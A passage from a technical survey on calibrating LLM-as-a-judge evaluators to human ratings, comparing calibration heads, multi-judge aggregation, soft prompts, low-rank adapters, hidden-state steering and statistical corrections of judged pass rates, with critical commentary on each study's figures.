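LLM-Rubric (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) was a forerunner of this approach. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as asking the judge nine questions about each conversation, each in a separate call. LLM-Rubric records the probability of every possible grade for each question, and a small model learns to predict human scores from these probabilities. The method needs access to the judge's probabilities, and nine calls take more compute than one because the judge has to process the conversation each time.

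SAJA asks all the questions in one call and uses only the grades in the judge's reply. For responses with 500 tokens of context, Kola and colleagues estimate that this costs $2,340 per million items, compared with $11,340 for nine separate calls per item. Combining the questions did not worsen the ranking on LLM-Rubric's data, where Spearman's rho was 0.28 either way.

Losing the probabilities matters more. On the same data, a head given full probabilities reached a rho of 0.37, while a head given only the judge's most likely grade for each question reached 0.28. Adding the second most likely grade, still without probabilities, brought rho back to 0.36. The second grade helps the head distinguish a judge that splits its probability between 3 and 4 from one that puts nearly all of it on 3. However, Kola and colleagues took the two grades from the probabilities. They assumed, but did not test,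 that a judge asked for its first and second choices would name the same grades.

These correlations should also be interpreted cautiously because the human labels are so noisy. Two people's ratings of the same conversation correlated at only 0.07, so even a judge that perfectly predicted the average rating of a large panel would correlate with a single rater at √0.07 ≈ 0.26. Kola and colleagues say their head exceeds the human level because it models individual annotators. Part of its correlation may therefore reflect who rated a conversation rather than how good it was.

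### Where SAJA's head helped

Under SAJA's basic rubric, the judge gives grades from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, coherence, fluency, safety, engagement and overall quality. A more detailed version splits these qualities into narrower ones, such as factual correctness and logical consistency. The head can be any small model that trains in under a minute on an ordinary processor. Kola and colleagues tried linear models, decision trees and small neural networks, usually with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

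The clearest gains were on the SummEval summaries. The table shows results for one kind of head, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Method | Spearman's rho | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| Isotonic regression on that score | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Head with the basic rubric | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Head with the detailed rubric | 0.74 | 0.42 |

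Isotonic regression fixed most of the scale error, and the extra features improved the ranking. The reported correlations imply that a constant prediction would have an error of about 0.7. The head has about two thirds less squared error than that constant prediction, a much stronger result than those on Summarize from Feedback.

The target may have made the task easier, though. SummEval's raters scored four qualities separately, so the "overall" human score is presumably an average of those four ratings. A head that receives separate grades is well suited to predicting that average. Kola and colleagues also do not mention grouping summaries by article when they split the data, although they grouped MT-Bench by question.

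The rho of 0.74 leaves more room for improvement than the reported human ceiling of 0.758 suggests. That ceiling is the correlation between one expert and the average of the other two, and the single expert's own noise lowers it. The correlation between pairs of experts was 0.634, which implies that a perfect judge could reach about 0.92 against the average of three experts.

Heads also helped weaker judges. Qwen-9B with a head reached a rho of 0.70 on SummEval, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1 without one and 0.72 for GPT-4.1 with the same kind of head.

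### Weak points on pairwise preferences

On MT-Bench, the best head raised agreement with human preferences from 78% to 86%, but ten of the twelve combinations of head and rubric did worse than the raw judge. The table also gives the AUC, which is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen comparison that response A won higher than one that A lost. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

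| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the judge's overall scores, with Platt scaling | 78% | 0.88 |
| Linear support vector machine, detailed rubric | 86% | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression, detailed rubric | 69% | 0.82 |
| XGBoost, detailed rubric | 80% | 0.85 |
| Neural network, detailed rubric | 62% | 0.90 |
| Linear support vector machine, basic rubric | 76% | 0.92 |

No head beat one-variable calibration on both measures. Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the raw score difference has the same AUC of 0.88 without any human labels. The head with 86% accuracy had a lower AUC.

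The support vector machine and logistic regression both separate wins from losses with a weighted sum of the features. They had the same AUC with the detailed rubric but differed by 17 points in accuracy, so much of that gap probably comes from their different cut-offs. The test set had only about 16 of MT-Bench's 80 questions, and picking the best of twelve results on such a small set overstates how good that result is.

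The head also needed many labels. With 20% of the training data, roughly 400 comparisons, its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. It rose to 0.75 with half the data and 0.82 with all of it. On SummEval, 20% of the data, about 250 summaries, was enough for a Pearson correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the full set. A rating carries more information than a single win or loss, which may explain part of the difference.

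The design of the features probably contributed. Kola and colleagues gave the head separate grades for A and B, so it had to learn from the data that an extra point for A should count as much as an extra point for B. Using the differences between the grades guarantees this equal weighting and halves the number of weights. If the head also has no constant term, the cut-off is fixed at 50% and needs no tuning.

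On LLM-Rubric's data, where the task was to separate good conversations from bad ones, the head lowered accuracy from 65% to 61% but raised the F1 score from 0.58 to 0.62. F1 combines the share of good conversations that were found with the share of picks that were correct.

### Letting people decide the uncertain cases

A head's confidence can determine which comparisons need human review. In SAJA's test on MT-Bench, the head automatically decided the 44% of comparisons where it was most confident and was right on 99.6% of them. Platt scaling could decide only 24% of comparisons at similar accuracy.

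The test set held at most about 520 comparisons, so the most confident 44% is at most about 230, and 99.6% accuracy on those means one mistake. Even if the comparisons were independent, one mistake in 230 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.4%, and comparisons that share a question are not independent. Kola and colleagues apparently chose the 44% cutoff after seeing the test results, which makes the 99.6% optimistic. That accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the reported AUC of 0.82, because a head that is right on 99.6% of its most confident 44% and on 86% overall would ordinarily have an AUC of at least 0.84.

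A team using triage should set the confidence threshold on one set of labels and measure the error rate on another. It should also keep sending a few confident cases to people so it can notice if the head starts making confident mistakes.

### Combining several judges

The features can also come from several judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges, each with its own rubric, to score 2,000 responses for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. They compared two models that learn to combine the scores. An additive model fits a separate curve to each judge's score and adds the results. A neural network can also learn interactions between scores, for example that clarity matters only when an answer is true.

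| Method | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges, rescaled | 0.498 |
| Best fitted straight line | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The neural network's lead of 0.003 over the additive model is negligible, and a person can inspect the additive model's curves, so the additive model is the better choice. The straight-line fit appears to use only the average of the ten scores, yet it achieved 60% of the additive model's gain over the rescaled average. Sprejer and colleagues do not report a linear model with a separate weight for each judge, which would show whether the curves are needed.

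The "human" scores came from Llama-3.1-405B playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the system learned to predict one language model's scores from those of other language models. The additive model explained 57.5% of the variance when each response had the score of one randomly chosen character, and 69.5% when it had the average score of all 14. The first figure is lower largely because the characters disagree, so the difference reflects noise in the labels more than the quality of the model.

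The harmlessness judge was among those that mattered least to the additive model. If few of the responses were harmful, the harmlessness score could explain little of the variation, and a head would learn to give it almost no weight. The head would then fail to penalise a harmful response when one appeared. Teams should deliberately include harmful responses in the anchor set, or handle serious faults with a separate rule that the head cannot override.

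Results against human labels are mixed. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) presents a method that learns from human annotations how to form a jury of judges. In judging whether summaries were faithful to their sources, the learned jury had a Kendall's tau of 0.70 on one dataset left out of training, compared with 0.64 for a fixed jury. On another such dataset, the fixed jury did better, with 0.68 compared with 0.63. The best single judge matched the better jury or came within 0.01 of it on both datasets, so a team should test its best judge alone before paying for several.

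### Reweighting 87 attributes

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive use of separate features. They asked 21 judges to compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as specificity, correctness and empathy. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts a preference from these comparisons, with one weight per attribute.

Their analysis suggests that this can work because judges often agree about how two responses differ but disagree about which is better. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, all 19 judges in this analysis found one home-workout plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found the other more insightful, yet the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the overall winner. Seven people who rated 21 contested cases also agreed more often on attribute comparisons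 (92.8%) than on overall choices (57.6%).

The 85.9% agreement rate excludes comparisons where either judge was undecided or changed its answer with the order of the responses, so it probably overstates agreement on close comparisons. Agreement was much lower on some of the most important attributes, at 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for a correct final answer, where chance agreement would be 50%. Reweighting can't help when the judge is wrong about which answer is correct.

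To calibrate the judges, Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to reference labels, separately for each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one benchmark with unusually clear style differences reduced the average gain from 5.49 to 3.99 points. The reference labels combined human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark answers, so the result shows that the judges can be fitted to a given standard, which is not always a human one.

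The weights that best match human preferences can differ sharply between datasets. Verbose responses tended to win in Nectar and lose in another dataset, so a verbosity weight learned on one would shift the judge's scores in the wrong direction on the other.

Cao and colleagues also varied the number of labels per dataset for four judges. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

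| Labels per dataset | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | +2.2 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 128 | +2.9 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| 256 | +4.0 | +4.1 | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| All training labels | +5.7 | +4.8 | +3.5 | +5.1 |

With 32 labels, the two larger judges got slightly worse. In a separate test with nine judges and three datasets, the gains flattened after 128 to 256 labels. Light fine-tuning of the judge did worse than reweighting at 256 labels, but did better for three of the four judges when both methods used all the training data.

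The method takes 174 calls per pair because it compares each attribute separately in both orders. A team can run it on a sample to find which attributes matter, then ask about only those. With just six attributes, reweighting was more accurate than listing the same six in the judge's prompt for three of the four judges, and nearly equal for the fourth.

### Choosing features and model size

Every weight in a head adds some error because it has to be estimated. In an ordinary linear regression with n labels, each extra weight increases the expected squared error by roughly 1/n of the error that would remain with perfect weights. A feature is worth adding if it explains more of the error than that. With 100 labels, each weight adds about 1%, so ten uninformative features increase the error by about 10%. Each weight adds about 0.2% with 500 labels and 0.02% with 5,000. Penalizing large weights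 reduces this added error, and so does choosing features before looking at the labels.

The following choices are a reasonable starting point for one task and one rubric.

| Labels | Features | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The judge's score and at most two others | Linear or logistic regression with a penalty |
| 500 | 5 to 15 rubric grades, or their differences for pairs | The same, or an additive model for ratings |
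| 5,000 | 20 to 90 attributes, or a compressed embedding | An additive model or decision trees, tested against a linear model |

With 100 labels, a head has little room to improve on a score map. Mukherjee and colleagues found that even linear rescaling gave no reliable gain with fewer than about 40 labels, and holding back 30 of 100 labels for testing leaves only 70 for fitting. The head's extra features should address a known fault in the judge, such as underrating short answers. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear Bayesian correction with a flexible neural network that reshapes the whole distribution of scores. With 100 labels, the linear correction matched the distribution of human scores better and had about the same error on individual items, but with 1,500 labels the network was better on every measure.

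With 500 ratings, a rubric-based head becomes a sensible default, since SAJA came close to its best result with about 250 rated summaries. The evidence for training on preferences is less clear. SAJA's head failed with about 400 comparisons, while JudgeProfile's head improved all four judges with 256. JudgeProfile's result deserves more weight because it averages over 17 datasets and its features are already comparisons. A team with 500 preferences should still check that the head orders pairs better than the raw score difference does.

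With 5,000 labels, a team can use more features and model nonlinear effects or interactions. An embedding of 4,096 numbers is still too large to use without a penalty, because by the same rule its weights would add about 80% to the error. Compressing it to 50 numbers would reduce that to 1%. Fine-tuning the judge's own weights also becomes a serious alternative at this size, because it can change what information the judge extracts from its input, whereas a head can only reweight the judge's existing outputs.

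## Adapting the judge itself with few parameters

Some judges' scores contain almost no information that a calibration head could use. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to rate a shopping chatbot's replies for toxicity from 1 to 5, where 5 means polite. People mostly gave 4s and 5s, but Qwen 3.5 0.8B mostly gave 1s and 2s. A score map could raise those scores, but it couldn't separate replies that the judge had scored alike. After the researchers trained a short addition to the model's input on human ratings, Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and people rose from −0.754 to 0.735.

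Adapting the judge itself is worthwhile when its output no longer contains the differences that people see. Some bad judges can be improved without it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B partly inverted the toxicity scale, and reversing its scores raised alpha from −0.539 to 0.391.

### Where a small change can go

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors between layers are called hidden states. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the logits for the tokens 1 to 5 determine the judge's probability for each grade. Training can change the input, the layers' weights or the hidden states.

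| Method | What training adds | Parameters in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Vectors placed before the judge's written prompt | 131,000 (32 vectors, Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | A small update to weight matrices in every layer | 10.1 million (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Hidden-state correction | A vector added to the hidden state at one layer | 115,000 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

A low-rank adapter reduces the number of trained parameters by restricting the form of the update. A weight matrix with 3,584 rows and columns contains 12.8 million numbers. The adapter keeps these fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and one with 16 rows, which together contain only 114,688 numbers. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) also used 16, called the adapter's rank, to train its raters. Adapters on four matrices in each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers contain only about 0.1%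 as many numbers as the model itself.

### How Human-Residual Steering works

Lyu and colleagues chose the third option. Their method, Human-Residual Steering, predicts how people's ratings of an item will be distributed, such as 20% giving it a 3 and 80% giving it a 4.

They first asked whether a change at one layer could correct the judge at all. For each item, they looked for the smallest vector they could add to the hidden state to make the remaining layers output the human distribution. They measured how each grade's logit responds to small changes in the hidden state, took a step that should close the gap between the judge's distribution and the human one, and repeated this three times. They call the result an oracle correction because finding it requires the human ratings that the judge is supposed to predict.

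The oracle brought the judge much closer to people's judgments, but this is weak evidence that a usable correction exists, because the oracle could adjust thousands of numbers to match only three to six logits. Lyu and colleagues treat the result only as motivation for their design.

Lyu and colleagues then tested whether different items need similar corrections. They collected the oracle corrections for the training items and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. Keeping eight directions preserved 84% of the oracle's improvement for Qwen2.5-7B and 99% for Llama-3.1-8B. A correction for a new item therefore needs about eight numbers instead of thousands.

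A linear formula, the router, predicts those eight numbers from the hidden state h and the judge's original logits for the grades. The corrected hidden state is

h′ = h + αVa,

where the columns of V are the eight directions, a contains the router's eight numbers, and α is an overall strength chosen on validation data. The judge's remaining layers, still frozen, turn h′ into a new distribution of grades. Training adjusts the router and V together.

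On HelpSteer2, the only dataset where Lyu and colleagues tested this, starting from random directions worked as well as starting from the oracle's, provided that training could change the random ones. Skipping the oracle would save about two hours of computing on that dataset.

### Learning from individual ratings

For graded scales, the training loss is the ranked probability score. On a five-point scale it is

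Σ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])², summed over k = 1 to 4.

F(k) is the predicted probability of a grade of k or lower, and 1[y ≤ k] is 1 if the person's grade y is k or lower and 0 otherwise. If the person gives a 5, a judge certain of a 4 gets a loss of 1, while a judge certain of a 1 gets a loss of 4. Cross-entropy would treat the two mistakes alike because it depends only on the probability assigned to the person's grade. Lyu and colleagues use cross-entropy only for unordered categories.

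The loss for each item is the average of the losses on its individual ratings. If two raters give a 4 and the third gives a 2, the loss is lowest when the judge puts two thirds of its probability on 4 and one third on 2.

### Results on the tasks used for fitting

The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's distribution p and the human distribution q. With m as the average of the two, it is

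√(½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)).

The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. If people split 70/30, a judge that predicts 50/50 has a distance of 0.14, and one that predicts 100/0 has a distance of 0.34.

Across 14 benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the average distance was 0.565 for the raw judge, 0.377 for the best output calibrator and 0.352 for Human-Residual Steering. Steering had the lowest distance on 13 of the benchmarks. Across four judges, including Qwen2.5-7B, it beat the best calibrator in 46 of 52 comparisons, even though Lyu and colleagues picked that calibrator for each benchmark after seeing the test results.

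The calibrator still achieved 88% of the improvement. It used Dirichlet calibration, an extension of Platt scaling that lets the judge's probability for each grade affect the corrected probability of every other grade. Correcting the judge's output could therefore fix most of the mismatch between its distribution and people's.

No method could have come close to 0 either, because most of these benchmarks have only about three ratings per item. If the true split is 70/30, the votes of three random raters will be an average distance of about 0.19 from it, so even a perfect prediction would appear wrong.

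The benefit of working inside the judge is clearer in the ranking. On the 11 benchmarks with graded scales, Human-Residual Steering raised the mean Spearman correlation with average human ratings from 0.449 to 0.579. SAJA's head, the best competing method that left the judge's weights frozen, reached 0.474, but it used at most 1,500 labelled items, whereas steering used up to 14,190. The extra labels can't explain the whole gap, because on SummEval's coherence ratings both methods had the same 960 training summaries, and the correlation was 0.666 with steering and 0.486 with SAJA's head. The gains were uneven, and on one of the dialogue criteria the correlation rose only from 0.614 to 0.618.

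Better distributions also reduce the number of human labels needed for a precise estimate. In a simulation on HelpSteer2, Lyu and colleagues estimated how often people find a response helpful by combining the judge's predictions for every item with human ratings for 10% of them. With the steered judge, the estimate was as precise as one made from 38% more human labels and no judge. The gain was 21% with Dirichlet calibration and 2% with the raw judge. These figures exclude the labels used for training.

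Steering also made some good predictions worse. On the quarter of HelpSteer2 responses where the raw judge was most accurate, the trained methods increased the error in 71% to 84% of cases. Part of this is unavoidable, because a judge that puts nearly all its probability on one grade has very little error when that grade happens to be right, and a more cautious prediction has more. Lyu and colleagues mixed the raw and steered predictions to limit the damage, but this reduced overall accuracy.

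### Low-rank adapters do better

*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) fine-tunes the judge's weights to match the distribution of human ratings, with a smaller loss term that rewards the majority label. Because a handful of ratings gives a noisy estimate of that distribution, the method trains on the least favourable distribution within a small distance of the observed one. Lyu and colleagues found no published code, so they rebuilt the method from its description with a rank-16 adapter.

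| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Jensen–Shannon distance | Spearman's rho | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.565 | 0.449 | 0 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 0.579 | up to 115,000 |
| Distributional fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.338 | 0.630 | 10.1 million |

Fine-tuning had the lower distance on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in ranking was larger, at 0.634 against 0.502.

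With enough labels and access to the weights, a low-rank adapter is a better default than steering. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning trains about 88 times as many parameters, but the adapter still takes up only about 20 megabytes when stored at 16 bits per number. On HelpSteer2, it trained in under four hours on a single consumer graphics card, while steering took just over three hours including the oracle. On ChaosNLI, steering took more than twice as long as the adapter, even without counting the oracle. A team can also merge an adapter into the judge's weights, so that grading takes no more computation than before, whereas steering has to run the upper layers twice for every item.

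### Why a proper reward teaches the judge to answer 70%

Human-Residual Steering reads probabilities from the judge's logits. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, instead trained judges to write down the probability that people prefer response B to response A. They compared two ways of spending 50,000 labels:

- Supervised training used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. If seven of the ten labels favoured B, the judge learned to write 0.7.
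- Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one label each. The judge wrote a probability p and received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label favoured B and 0 if not.

The second approach may seem unable to teach the judge about disagreement, since no single label can express a 70/30 split. But suppose 70% of people prefer B. The average reward for writing p is

0.7 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.3 × (1 − p²) = 0.79 − (p − 0.7)²,

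which is highest at p = 0.7. This reward is the Brier score turned upside down, so it has the same property as any proper scoring rule. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, the log of the probability given to the preferred response. The table compares both with a reward that isn't proper, the plain probability given to the preferred response.

| Judge writes | Average Brier reward | Average log reward | Average plain reward |
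|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −2.07 | 0.70 |

Under the plain reward, the judge does best by claiming certainty. The log reward penalizes false certainty so heavily that Li and colleagues had to cap the penalty, and they suspect it made training less stable. The Brier reward gave better results on nearly every measure.

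Li and colleagues updated all the weights of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but the same targets and rewards could train a low-rank adapter. The table gives the mean squared error against the share of ten labels that favoured B.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the logits | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised training, 5,000 × 10 labels | 0.097 | 0.114 |
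| Reinforcement learning, 50,000 × 1 label | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Temperature scaling, which fits one number, calibrated Gemma better than supervised training of its nine billion parameters. It also had a slightly lower expected calibration error than reinforcement learning, 0.083 against 0.088, so the paper's claim that its methods perform best on every measure is too strong. Reinforcement learning did improve the verdicts, which temperature scaling cannot do, raising Gemma's agreement with the majority label from 81% to 87%. It also reduced position bias. After training on every pair in both orders, Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders in 90% of cases, up from 65%.

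Li and colleagues conclude that a labeling budget is better spent on many prompts with one label each than on fewer prompts with ten. That agrees with the advice to label more items, but the experiment changed the training method along with the labels. Supervised training treats a number as text, so when the target is 0.7, writing 0.8 can be penalized as much as writing 0.1. The Brier reward depends on the size of the error, and this alone could explain some of the difference in results.

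The labels also came from a model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which supplied about 110,000 of them, each time playing a randomly chosen persona, so the judges learned to predict its simulated disagreement. The one test against people used PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with three human labels each. Gemma trained with the Brier reward matched the human majority on 73.2%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, although their F1 scores were almost equal at 0.622 and 0.618. The comparison did not include the untrained Gemma, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. It also tested only verdicts, so it is still unknown whether people split 70/30 when the judge writes 0.7.

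### A soft prompt that learns how annotators rate

Janusko and colleagues did use human ratings. Their dataset, FairBotBench, contains conversations between customers and a shopping chatbot. Three people rated each reply for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Janusko and colleagues froze four open models and, for each combination of model and quality, trained 32 input vectors on 9,615 replies to predict the rounded average rating. The vectors work like extra words at the start of the prompt, but their values don't have to match any real word.

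On 1,941 test replies, soft prompts improved agreement with people in all 12 combinations of model and quality. Qwen 3.5 9B with soft prompts beat two hosted models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. However, the results for each soft prompt come from whichever of two starting points did better on the test set. The hosted models also received only a short rubric, and the rubric's wording mattered. Giving the untrained Qwen 3.5 9B the annotators' full guideline raised its alpha for toxicity from −0.398 to 0.757. Soft prompts still beat the full guideline in every combination, but the guideline is worth trying first because it requires no training.

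A control experiment tested whether any disturbance of the input would help. Random, untrained vectors sometimes improved the worst judges, apparently because those judges stopped giving nearly every reply the same score. Trained vectors did better than random ones in almost every case.

Janusko and colleagues also removed the written rubric and kept only the trained vectors. Agreement rose slightly for Qwen 3.5 9B but fell for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.752 to 0.583 on toxicity. The Qwen result suggests that the vectors had absorbed the raters' policy, including habits that aren't in the rubric. This makes the judge harder to audit, because nobody can read the vectors. Later changes to the rubric may also have less effect than the team expects.

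The study didn't compare soft prompts with low-rank adapters, so it doesn't show which is better for the same labels.

### A reward with a calibration penalty

The Indian company Gnani.AI trained a judge on a much larger scale. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, started from a 26-billion-parameter model and used 262,834 training examples, most of them in Indian languages. The judge generates reasoning about two responses, then outputs a helpfulness score for each and a verdict on which is better and by how much.

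Reinforcement learning gives it 4 points for choosing the right side, then subtracts a calibration penalty:

1.2 × H(error in the stated lead) + 0.6 × H(error in each helpfulness score).

H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme labels don't dominate. If the judge picks the right side and its only error is overstating the lead by one step, the penalty is 0.6, leaving a reward of 3.4. If it overstates the lead by three steps, the penalty is 4.05, which cancels the whole reward for the correct choice. The judge loses another 0.5 points for contradicting its own scores and 8 points for failing to give a readable verdict.

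The Huber penalty also lets the judge keep learning when all its attempts at an item choose the same side, which happened in 78% of cases. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same item, so a reward only for choosing the right side would have taught the judge nothing from those items. The Huber penalty trains the judge to match the strength of a labelled preference, whereas the Brier reward trains it to state the probability that people hold that preference.

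The finished judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Raj and colleagues don't report results without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. Gemini Flash produced the preference labels for the Indian languages, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not validated the judge against the preferences of people who speak them.

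### What adaptation costs

All these methods need access to the judge's weights. Human-Residual Steering leaves them unchanged but still has to read the hidden states and send gradients back through the upper layers, which providers of hosted judges don't normally allow. A team using a hosted judge can only correct its output or switch to an open model.

The added parameters also work only with the model they were trained on. A new base model has different hidden states, often of a different size, so it needs newly trained parameters. The old human labels remain usable if the task and rubric haven't changed, so the anchor set is more valuable than the adapter. Changing the task is also a problem, since Lyu and colleagues found that a correction trained on one benchmark usually did much worse on another.

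Small label sets are the most common obstacle. Lyu and colleagues trained three methods on reduced label sets and measured each method's loss on test items.

| Dataset and training items | Dirichlet calibration | Human-Residual Steering | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK, 100 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| SummEval coherence, 100 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| DynaSent, 100 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
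| DynaSent, 1,000 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |

With 100 items, the output calibrator was best on two of the three datasets, but with 1,000, fine-tuning was clearly ahead. These figures overstate how well the methods do with the smallest sets, because every method could also use the full validation data, which for DynaSent meant another 3,707 labelled sentences. With a few hundred labels, a team should correct the output first and adapt the judge only if held-out labels show a clear gain.

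An overfitted adapter can seem to work. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) trained low-rank adapters on a small set of human choices about how to divide resources fairly, which is a different task from judging. Phi-4-14B improved on some questions only because it had learned to give the most common human answer, whether or not the division was fair. On other questions, Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell by more than 40%. Comparing the adapted judge with a rule that always gives the most common human label would expose the kind of failure seen in Phi-4-14B.

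## Testing the calibrated judge and reporting its results

A calibrated judge should be tested on human labels that were not used to calibrate it. The team sets these labels aside before fitting anything, keeps related items on the same side of the split, and uses the test labels only once. If the team tries six corrections on the test labels and keeps the best, its score is partly due to luck, so the team should use the fitting labels to choose between corrections. When there are few fitting labels, cross-fitting lets the team use all of them for both fitting and evaluation. The team splits them into five parts, fits the correction on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every item has a prediction from a correction fitted without its label.

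The final test compares the corrected judge with the raw judge and with a constant prediction computed from the fitting labels. The constant should be the mean label for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the most common label for accuracy. Since all three methods predict the same items, the team should compute the difference in error between methods on each item and put a confidence interval around the average difference. Separate intervals for each method can hide a small but consistent advantage, because hard items raise the errors of all three.

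Errors can also cancel in the overall result. If a corrected judge scores summaries 0.5 points too high and emails 0.5 points too low, its average bias over equal numbers of both is 0. The team should therefore compare average judge and human scores for each task and for each level of the corrected score. Checking every combination of task and level usually takes too many labels. With 200 test labels, four tasks and five score levels, each combination has ten labels on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.25 for each combination, compared with 0.11 for each task and 0.13 for each level.

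The main measure depends on what the judge is for.

| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems | The share of system pairs in the human order, and the error in the gap between systems |
| Estimating an average or a pass rate | The signed bias, and the share of 95% intervals that contain the human value (their coverage) |
| Deciding single cases | How many of the judge's passes people would fail, and how many of its fails they would pass |

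Accuracy is a poor measure for pass-or-fail judges when most responses pass. If people pass 95% of responses, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate. Youden's J avoids this problem. It equals sensitivity (the share of the responses people pass that the judge also passes) plus specificity (the share of the responses people fail that the judge also fails) minus 1. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by J.

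### Correcting a pass rate

Sensitivity and specificity also make it possible to correct a pass rate. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 62% of a large set of responses. If people would pass a share θ of them, the judge passes 90% of those and 20% of the rest:

0.62 = 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.2 + 0.7θ.

Solving for θ gives 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.60. In general, θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J, where p is the raw pass rate. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

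The raw rate is only 2 points off here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The same judge would report 34% for a system with a true pass rate of 20%, and 83% for one with a true rate of 90%. It overestimates true rates below two thirds and underestimates those above. It also shrinks every improvement to 70% of its real size, since J is 0.7.

### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and an error in any of them moves it. An error of 1 point in the raw pass rate moves the result by 1 / 0.7 = 1.4 points. The same error in the specificity moves it by (1 − θ) / 0.7, or 0.6 points, and in the sensitivity by θ / 0.7, or 0.9 points. Squaring these effects and adding up the variances gives

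SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of responses with only a judge verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled responses that people failed and passed. With 10,000 judged responses and 200 labelled ones, of which people passed 120, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00002, 0.00032 and 0.00027. The standard error is 0.035, so the 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.67.

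An interval based only on the judge's 10,000 verdicts would run from 0.61 to 0.63 and miss the corrected value of 0.60. Collecting more verdicts would narrow that interval but not correct its center. In the corrected interval, 96% of the variance comes from the 200 human labels, so more verdicts would hardly narrow it.

Lee and colleagues adjust the interval for small samples. Among other changes, they add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group, so that a judge with no mistakes on ten labels doesn't count as perfect. They tested the method on the win rates of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but their average widths were 18 to 27 points, too wide to separate similar chatbots.

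### Prediction-powered inference

For ratings, the team can estimate the judge's average error directly. Suppose the judge's mean score on 10,000 responses is 3.8. People rate a separate random sample of 200, and their scores average 0.5 below the judge's. The estimated human average for the whole set is 3.8 − 0.5 = 3.3.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method. It assumes nothing about how the judge makes its errors, but the labelled responses have to represent the whole set. The estimate adds two independent averages, so its variance is the sum of theirs:

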